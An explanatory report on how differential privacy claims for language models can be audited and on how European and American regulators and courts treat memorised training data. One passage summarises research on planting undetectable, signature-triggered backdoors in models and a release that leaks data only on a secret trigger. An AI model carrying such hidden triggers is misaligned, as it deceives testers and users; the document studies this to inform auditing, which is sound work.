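A verifier who knows nothing about the procedure also needs a number of runs that grows almost in proportion to the number of possible results. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible results. If the verifier has a full description of the procedure, the best test that Gilbert and McMillan give needs a number of runs proportional to the square root of the number of possible results, which is still infeasible for a language model.

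They conclude that either the verifier must accept a weaker guarantee, with a larger δ and permission to fail on a small share of datasets, or the company must give the verifier more information or access. Raising δ to 0.01, for example, lowers 1/δ² to 10,000.

### Estimating epsilon from outputs

A verifier might settle for an estimate of ε instead of a verdict. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can estimate ε reliably for every procedure. For any method and any margin of error, there is some procedure for which the estimate will almost certainly be wrong by more than that margin. This is again because the true ε may depend on a rare result that never appears in the sample.

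Estimation becomes possible if the verifier can assume that the noise follows a smooth curve over a limited range. The verifier runs the procedure many times on each of two inputs, draws a histogram of each set of results and compares the bar heights. In a test with a standard type of noise, this method needed about 400 times fewer samples than the theory required. The noise in DP-SGD is also smooth. However, each run in that test produced a single number, while a training run produces a billion weights or more.

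The company could also lie about how smooth its noise is. If the estimate contradicts the company's ε, the company has misdescribed either the ε or the noise. If the estimate agrees, the company may be honest, or it may have used irregular noise that makes the estimate misleading. Gorla and colleagues propose an extra check for such noise, but it misses cases in which the noise is only slightly less smooth than the company says.

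### Triggers that no tester can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a developer can use digital signatures to hide behaviour in a model that labels examples. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The developer builds this check into the model, which then behaves normally on every input except those carrying a valid signature. The paper proves that to find one of those inputs by querying the finished model, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The release that Che and colleagues constructed shows the same danger for memorised text, because it leaks its training data only in response to a secret trigger.

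None of these results shows that ordinary models behave this way. The verification proofs rely on procedures designed to produce revealing results only rarely, and someone has to plant a signature check on purpose. Ordinary training involves no secret key, and researchers have recovered plenty of memorised text from real models with fairly simple prompts. The theorems matter most when a tester has reason to distrust the developer, because no number of queries can rule out deliberate concealment. If the developer is honest, the more likely problem is a mistake in the code or calculations, which an audit can sometimes catch.

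### Turning guesses into an epsilon

An audit tests a privacy claim with a membership inference attack. In the traditional version, the auditor trains many models:

1. The auditor writes a canary.
2. Before each training run, a coin toss decides whether the canary goes into the data.
3. The auditor trains the model with the procedure under test.
4. A score measures how strongly the model responds to the canary, for example by the probability it gives to the text. If the score passes a threshold, the auditor guesses that the canary was included.
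5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin tosses.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary in which the auditor guessed "included". The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without it in which the auditor made the same guess. The auditor should choose the threshold using separate runs, because picking the best threshold after seeing the results makes the attack look more successful than it was.

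The definition of differential privacy applies to any set of results, including all the weights that would lead the auditor to guess "included". Training produces such weights with probability TPR if the canary is in the data and FPR if it isn't. So

TPR ≤ exp(ε) × FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the true-positive rate is 20%, the false-positive rate is 1% and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. A company that claimed an ε of 2 would be wrong, because that would limit the true-positive rate to about 7.4%, but a company that claimed an ε of 8 would pass.

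Auditors have only counts from a limited number of runs, so they must allow for chance. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models, half with the canary, and guesses "included" for 100 of the 500 models with it and 5 of the 500 without it. At 95% confidence, the true-positive rate could be as low as 16.6% and the false-positive rate as high as 2.3%. These rates prove only that ε is at least about 2.0.

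The number of runs also limits what the auditor can prove. If all 1,000 guesses were correct, the same calculation would give a lower bound of 4.9 for ε. This audit therefore could not disprove a claim of ε = 5, even for a procedure with no privacy protection.

### Many canaries in one training run

Training a large model a thousand times is infeasible. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a separate coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and trains the model. According to *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026), the auditor then guesses "included" for the highest-scoring canaries and "excluded" for the lowest-scoring ones, and makes no guess about the rest.

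Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. If δ is zero, the finished model can change those odds by a factor of at most exp(ε), so the chance of a correct guess is at most

p = exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε))

The probability p is 73% for an ε of 1 and 98.2% for an ε of 4. The auditor compares the number of correct guesses with the number of heads from a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the coin would produce at least that many heads less than 5% of the time, the auditor rejects the claim. A positive δ adds a correction. The scores can influence one another because they all come from the same model, but the calculation is still valid because the coin tosses are independent.

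That influence weakens the audit. Training on one canary also changes the scores of similar canaries, whether or not they were included. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Detectability without Interference*, using a small image classifier trained without differential privacy. The traditional audit used one canary and 1,288 training runs, which took 167.5 hours on a graphics processor. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it had a true-positive rate of 72%. The one-run audit used 1,000 specially designed canaries, took about 1.3 hours including the design work, and had a true-positive rate of 31%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since one describes a single canary across many models and the other describes many canaries in one model.

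### What a passed audit is worth

A procedure can pass an audit simply because the auditor made too few guesses. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a one-run audit of software that extracts common phrases from many users' writing. An AI research agent had designed the software to be differentially private. To check the audit, the experiment included a version without noise, which had no privacy protection. The auditor made 100 guesses about this version and got them all right.

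An audit that got all 100 guesses right still could not reject a claim that ε was 4. At that ε, each guess can be right up to 98.2% of the time, and 0.982¹⁰⁰ is about 0.16. With the correction for δ, the probability of a perfect score was 0.168, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If δ is negligible, rejecting an ε of 4 takes about 165 correct guesses in a row, and rejecting an ε of 8 takes about 8,900.

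For the version with noise, 160 of the audit's 300 guesses over three runs were correct, barely more than the 150 expected by chance. This is mild evidence that the noise works. Kulkarni reports the result only for transparency and relies on a mathematical proof for the privacy guarantee.

An audit can also establish a lower bound on ε that is far below the guaranteed upper bound. When Dagréou and colleagues trained their classifier privately with an ε of 10, auditing it with their best canaries gave a lower bound of only 0.98 on average, and using ordinary images from the same collection gave 0.21. The true leakage may have been small, since the auditors saw only the finished model's outputs, but the attack may also have been too weak to detect all of it.

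Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Let's Ask Gauss* how much an audit's result depends on the method of analysis. They audited the same type of network on the same image collection, with a promised ε of 8 and access to every noisy update. Using three methods of analysis, they proved values of 3.3, 4.7 and 6.7 for the same guarantee. An auditor using only the first method could have concluded that the training was more than twice as private as promised, although much of the gap between 3.3 and 8 came from the analysis.

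Kulkarni's test without noise is good practice because passing an audit is very weak evidence of privacy if the same audit fails to flag the procedure with its privacy protection removed.

### Choosing the canaries

An audit's result can depend on the choice of canary. Dagréou and colleagues also audited a classifier trained without differential privacy or the usual measures against memorisation. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they detected only 6% of ordinary images, which is close to guessing, but all of the images they had deliberately mislabelled.

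Each result is accurate for the kind of canary it used. A model learns little from another typical photograph of a cat, but it has to memorise a photograph of a cat labelled as a lorry to reproduce that label. Mrs Tarrant's phone number is more like the mislabelled cat. The guarantee covers every possible record, so an auditor should test it with the most detectable canaries available.

Strange canaries also gave the higher figures in an audit at Meta. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, tested a system that produces synthetic text without training a model on private data. A server proposes candidate texts, users' devices vote for those closest to their own writing, and the system adds noise to the totals. The auditors inserted a known user and planted canaries, which were candidate texts designed to attract that user's votes. The strongest attack proved that ε was at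 least 0.68 with natural text and at least 1.11 with random strings, while the guaranteed maximum was about 1.7. Each figure took a million trials with the user present and a million without, and the researchers say such an audit takes substantial resources to run on a live product.

But random text isn't always the best canary for a language model. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, June 2026) describes canaries that Google researchers made by having a model write emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. The emails were odd but kept some of the structure of ordinary language. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails plus 3,000 of these canaries and held back another 3,000 for comparison.

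Canaries generated at the highest temperatures were the easiest to detect, but moderate temperatures worked better for extracting a canary's last ten tokens from its first 50. Strings of completely random tokens were harder to detect unless they appeared 30 times, perhaps because they were difficult to learn with a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights.

These canaries are also practical because the auditor can write them without seeing any private data, read them freely, and repeat them to test how well the procedure protects a secret that several records share. But they take up space in the training data. With ten copies of each, they replaced 6.4% of the emails, and the researchers suggest using fewer in a real product.

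### Auditing synthetic data

Some organisations train a model on private records but release only the synthetic text it writes. For example, a hospital might share synthetic discharge reports with researchers. Searching these for copied sentences could miss a leak, because a real report can slightly change the word choice across thousands of synthetic ones without appearing in any of them.

Mitchell and colleagues audited such text by generating 100,000 synthetic emails from the model that had seen the canaries and fine-tuning a fresh copy of Gemma on them. They checked whether this second model gave higher probabilities to the canaries in the original training data than to those they had held back. This test detected far more leakage than an earlier method that counted pairs of neighbouring tokens. The second model could also complete some of the canaries, although it was fine-tuned only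 on synthetic emails.

Releasing the synthetic emails still exposed much less than releasing the model would have. The main experiments used no differential privacy and focused on canaries that appeared ten times, so a record that appears once might leave no detectable trace. The researchers say a low audit result is "necessary but often insufficient" for regarding a model as private, and recommend using DP-SGD as well.

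### Finding mistakes in private software

An audit is most useful when it finds a violation. A pass may only mean that the attack was weak, but an attack that succeeds more often than the guarantee allows is strong evidence against the claim. The AI agent in Kulkarni's study found an error in the proof behind a 2020 method, using a counterexample with only three items. A one-run audit then showed that software based on the method did not meet its stated guarantee.

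Agrawal and colleagues planted three realistic mistakes in DP-SGD software that was supposed to guarantee an ε of 8. An audit catches a mistake if it shows that the actual ε is above 8.

| Mistake | True epsilon | Original one-run audit (2023) | Refined audit (2025) | New audit (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
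| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Examples sampled twice as often as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The original audit caught none of the mistakes, the 2025 version caught two and the new one caught all three. The older methods reduce each canary's score to a guess about whether it was included, which discards how high or low the score was. The new one uses the scores themselves. Each score is a sum over thousands of noisy updates, so the scores of included and excluded canaries form two bell curves, and the distance between the curves gives an ε. A mistake that changed the shape of the curves could make this calculation unreliable. The auditor also needs to see every update, which an outsider normally can't.

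Even when an audit detects a mistake, it doesn't show where the mistake is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that inspects the software itself. Private software must add enough noise to a number to match how much one record can change it. Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the total and adds noise suited to a change of 1. With three records the doubled total is 6, and with four it is 8, so one record changes it by 2 and the program needs twice as much noise.

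The tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record and makes the noisy steps return the same values both times. Everything outside those steps should then be identical, and the numbers going into them should differ by no more than the program assumes. In 12 open-source libraries, the researchers found 13 privacy violations, including these:

- SmartNoise limited extreme values in the data, then calculated a statistic from the original data.
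- Synthcity's formula for the amount of noise could give zero, so the software would release the true value.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could run two private steps but count the privacy cost of only one.
- Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, based one of its settings on the exact number of training records, which can reveal whether one record is present in a small dataset. Somebody had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

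The researchers stopped at the first fault in each implementation, so there may be more. They found no faults in the DP-SGD code of Google's JAX-Privacy. As with other tests, a clean result covers only the datasets and parts of the program that the tester tried. But the tool is practical for developers to run whenever they change the code, and it shows which step failed.

### Code, base models and proofs of training

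Outsiders often can't run even an ordinary audit, because the canaries have to be in the training data before training starts. They can publish canaries on web pages and hope that a developer collects them, but filters may remove odd text, so more reliable checks need the developer's help.

Reviewing the code is the most direct way to check an ε, because the guarantee is a property of the procedure. A reviewer can compare the clipping, sampling and noise with the assumptions in the privacy calculation. This is easier if the developer uses a library such as OpenDP, which restricts programmers to operations that experts have checked. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets the definition, but developers usually have to rewrite the program in a specialised language, and few do. A code review doesn't show that the developer ran the reviewed code on the data it described,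 or that the released weights came from that run.

Testing the base model can find memorised text that safety training hides, as the comparison between ChatGPT and its sibling model showed, but it can't confirm an ε. An auditor who also had the training data could look for the Harrow Lane minutes in it and test the base model on them. Mrs Tarrant would learn more from that than from an ε for the whole training run.

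A cryptographic proof of training could fill the gap that a code review leaves. The company would first publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset, so that it could not switch datasets later. It would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince outsiders, without revealing the data, that a stated program turned that dataset into the released weights. The proof could distinguish between two procedures that release identical weights.

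Cebere and colleagues point out that these proofs show only that the company followed the stated procedure, which may not itself be private. If the code contained SmartNoise's mistake, the privacy claim would be false even though the proof was valid, so outsiders would need both the proof and a review of the code. The proof would also have to cover any deduplication before training, or the guarantee might not extend to the original records.

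The proof would also have to show that the company had no control over the random noise, because a company that could choose the noise could pick values that hid very little. For VaultGemma, the proof would have to cover about 52 billion separately clipped gradients, so a small model fine-tuned on one hospital's records would be a more realistic place to start.

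## What regulators and courts accept as evidence

Regulators and judges have to decide cases without cryptographic proofs of training, and often without searching the training data themselves. How much passing a privacy test helps a developer depends partly on who has the burden of proof. European privacy regulators expect developers to show that nobody could reasonably recover personal data from their models. In a copyright case, the plaintiff normally has to show that copying happened.

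### The European test for an anonymous model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. A developer therefore has a lot to gain by showing that its model is anonymous, because the GDPR then wouldn't apply to running the model, even if the developer had used personal data unlawfully to train it.

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, how to judge such claims. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

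- somebody extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- somebody obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The likelihood of a leak must be "insignificant" for every person in the data, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should weigh the cost and time involved, the available technology, and the chance that the model reaches people who were not meant to have it.

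The test applies to every person, so a low average risk isn't enough. Neither is a random sample that shows no memorization, like the one Google reported for VaultGemma. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so each regulator has to decide how small a risk it will accept.

The EDPB says that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It also tells regulators to consider the risk from people with direct access to the model, whom an output filter would not stop. Regulators should therefore look at how the developer made the model as well as at its test results: which sources the developer used, what personal data it removed, and whether it trained with differential privacy. They should also ask for code reviews and for records of who tested the model, when and how.

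If a regulator isn't convinced by these documents that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if it hasn't found a leak.

### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had concluded instead, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that language models store no personal data, although the GDPR still covers their training and outputs. Under this view, a person could ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot says about them, but could not demand changes to the model.

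The authority's main argument is that individual tokens do not identify anyone, and that a model's weights record only how tokens tend to follow one another. The name Mia Müller, for example, enters a model as four tokens, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The authority contrasts these with a vehicle identification number, which exists to identify one particular car.

This argument would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, because the file stores letters as numbers and no single letter identifies anyone. Yet the file can still contain Mia Müller's address. The important question is whether someone can get the fragments back in the right order. Carlini, who led the GPT-2 study, points out in an essay on privacy and copyright that GPT-2 produced training text word for word when given no meaningful input, so the text must have come from the weights.

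The Hamburg DPA also says that developers can't adjust particular weights without risking the whole model. But *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers changed specific facts in language models.

Hamburg's second argument is that extraction attacks may be both illegal and disproportionately difficult, and EU law disregards ways of identifying people that are either. The attacks take expertise and money, and researchers need the training data to confirm that the output is real. Hamburg relies on a paragraph of a 2016 judgment about internet addresses, and the EDPB cites the same paragraph for its much stricter test.

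Extraction can be cheaper than Hamburg assumed, as the $200 attack on ChatGPT and the $2.44 *Harry Potter* run showed. Attackers also do not always need the training data to check what they extract, because they can verify a phone number by calling it. But Hamburg's point about effort may still hold for many private records that appear only once in the training data.

Hamburg's view would reduce the work for companies that use other developers' models. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that under the opposing view these companies have to investigate whether the developer trained the model lawfully, which takes considerable effort.

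### Guidance and legislation since the opinion

France's regulator, CNIL, follows the EDPB. CNIL (2025) confirmed in July that the GDPR often applies to models because they memorise training data, and it has since published a method for developers, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). If a quick test extracts training text, the model has memorised it, but CNIL warns that failing to extract any doesn't rule out memorisation.

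CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital takes a model pretrained on public data and fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries then extract personal data from the public training data. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are equally exposed, or try harder attacks to find out whether they are better protected.

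CNIL also accepts that using a product may fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it isn't anonymous, as long as the product's filters and access limits make extraction sufficiently unlikely. The company must always test the whole product against attacks, and users must have no realistic way of getting at the model itself. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't meet the second condition.

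A model can also stop counting as anonymous as attacks improve, so CNIL tells developers to repeat their analysis regularly. If someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. A developer that did a thorough analysis may not be at fault if the attack was unforeseeable, but CNIL could still require it to retrain or withdraw the model. To make testing cheaper, CNIL and three partners set up *PANAME*, an 18-month project to build a shared software library.

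More general rules are still in draft. The EDPB consulted on its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) until 30 October 2026. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each could do with it. If regulators applied this to models, a customer who can only send prompts might hold no personal data even though the developer, who has the weights, does.

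In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states rejected the change in the position they agreed in October 2026. The same position would let companies develop and run AI models on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). That would make it easier to justify having personal data in a model, but wouldn't change how regulators decide whether a model contains personal data. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament isn't expected to settle its position until February 2027.

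### NIST on differential privacy claims

In March 2025, the US standards body NIST published final guidelines to help people evaluate one kind of evidence, a claim of differential privacy, and what NIST (2025) calls the "promises made (and not made)". For example, NIST mentions vendors who might promise that their software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) organizes the things to check as a pyramid and describes common "privacy hazards", which arise when people implement the mathematics in software. In an earlier talk on the draft, Near, Darais and colleagues warned that bugs are easy to introduce and hard to detect, and recommended well-tested libraries.

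An article on NIST's website shows why such bugs are hard to find by looking at outputs. In its example, a program should add a certain amount of random noise to a count of 2,000, but a mistake halves the noise. Ten results from the faulty program and ten from the correct one all fall close to 2,000, so a reader would struggle to tell them apart. A buyer therefore has to ask how the vendor calculated and implemented its epsilon, but the guidelines are only advice and don't oblige the vendor to answer.

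### Munich and London on whether weights hold copies

The first two major rulings on whether a model itself contains copies came a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself copying, separate from the copies in ChatGPT's replies.

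The Munich court had direct evidence of extraction. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, which were in OpenAI's training data, and the court considered them too long and complex to match by coincidence. The court found it irrelevant that the weights held the lyrics only as probabilities. OpenAI has appealed.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the model's outputs during the trial, after Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them. Getty also accepted that the model's weights did not store its photographs, but argued that the model could still count as an "infringing copy" because making it had involved copying. The judge disagreed, but gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

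The two courts therefore answered different questions. Getty hadn't tried to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised anything, so the London ruling is not evidence that it hadn't. Blocking the prompts helped remove the outputs from the case, but it could not have changed the model's weights.

### Two American cases without copied outputs

Lemley and Cooper point out that American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. In two rulings from June 2025, judges in California accepted training on books as fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, but the rulings differed in how they treated the lack of copied outputs.

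In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the authors who sued didn't claim that Claude had given any user a copy of their books. Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books, and noted that Anthropic had put filters between the models and users. He therefore didn't rule on what the weights contained. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books it had downloaded.

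In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria relied on test results to conclude that Meta's Llama models could not reproduce enough of the plaintiffs' books to matter. Even prompts designed to draw out copied text had not made the models produce more than about 50 words from any of the books.

The tests were useful evidence about the books they covered, but they would have been misleading about Llama in general. One Llama model had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book but very little of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

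### The disputed rates in the *New York Times* case

The largest body of test results comes from the lawsuit that *The New York Times* and other news organisations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 4 September 2026 both sides asked the judge to rule without a trial. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the figures in their filings.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 million ChatGPT conversations, searched by OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim copies, or 0.00012% |
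| Rates calculated by the news organisations' experts | 0.000002% to 0.00011%, depending on the publisher |
| More than 68,000 outputs from prompts covering 710 works | No verbatim copies |
| More than 250 million adversarial prompts from the news organisations' experts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, with less than 4.4% of each recovered on average |

The two sides broadly agree that copying is very rare in ordinary conversations. The longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words, and only the second clearly passes the usual minimum of about 37. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would still contain about 1,200 copies.

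The 68,000 clean outputs are weaker evidence than they seem. By the 3/N rule, they show only that copying occurs in fewer than about one output in 23,000. The rate in real conversations was already far lower, at about one in 830,000.

The experts used the adversarial prompts to measure how much text the models could reproduce. They used unreleased models and settings available only to software developers, so their results don't show what ordinary ChatGPT users would see. But 2.6% could mean up to about 280,000 articles, if the claims cover all 10.8 million that Rijo's outlet associates with the case.

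### Ease of extraction as a legal standard

Lemley and Cooper think that courts applying current American law will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a particular work if someone can easily extract it, and doesn't otherwise. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley disclosed that he had previously represented the defendants in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

The standard has practical advantages for copyright. A court could treat *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* differently in the same model, and nobody would have to look for passages too improbable ever to appear. But whether a model counts as containing a copy could change when somebody discovers a better prompt. The same weights might also count as containing a copy if a company publishes them but not if it keeps them behind effective safeguards.

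A standard based on how easily most people could extract something would be too lenient for privacy. Few readers would spend $500 to extract a novel they could buy for $15, so such an expensive attack does a publisher little harm. But an abusive former partner might gladly spend that much to find Mrs Tarrant's phone number. He would need to succeed only once, and he would still have the number after the model was patched. He might also know her name, street and illness, and so try prompts that no tester had thought of.

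A court used to looking for long passages could also overlook the leak. Her number has only seven digits after the area code, far shorter than the usual 50-token minimum. But the chance of guessing seven random digits is one in ten million, so even a match this short can be strong evidence of memorisation.

Privacy law has to consider how much effort extraction takes. If any theoretical possibility of extraction were a violation, even an attack needing 10²¹ attempts would make a model unlawful. The EDPB's test also considers cost and time, but it applies them to each person and leaves the developer to show that the risk is insignificant. This test serves Mrs Tarrant better than a rate averaged over conversations, because the rate would still have been 0.00012% if one of the 24 copies in OpenAI's logs had been her phone number and the name of her clinic.
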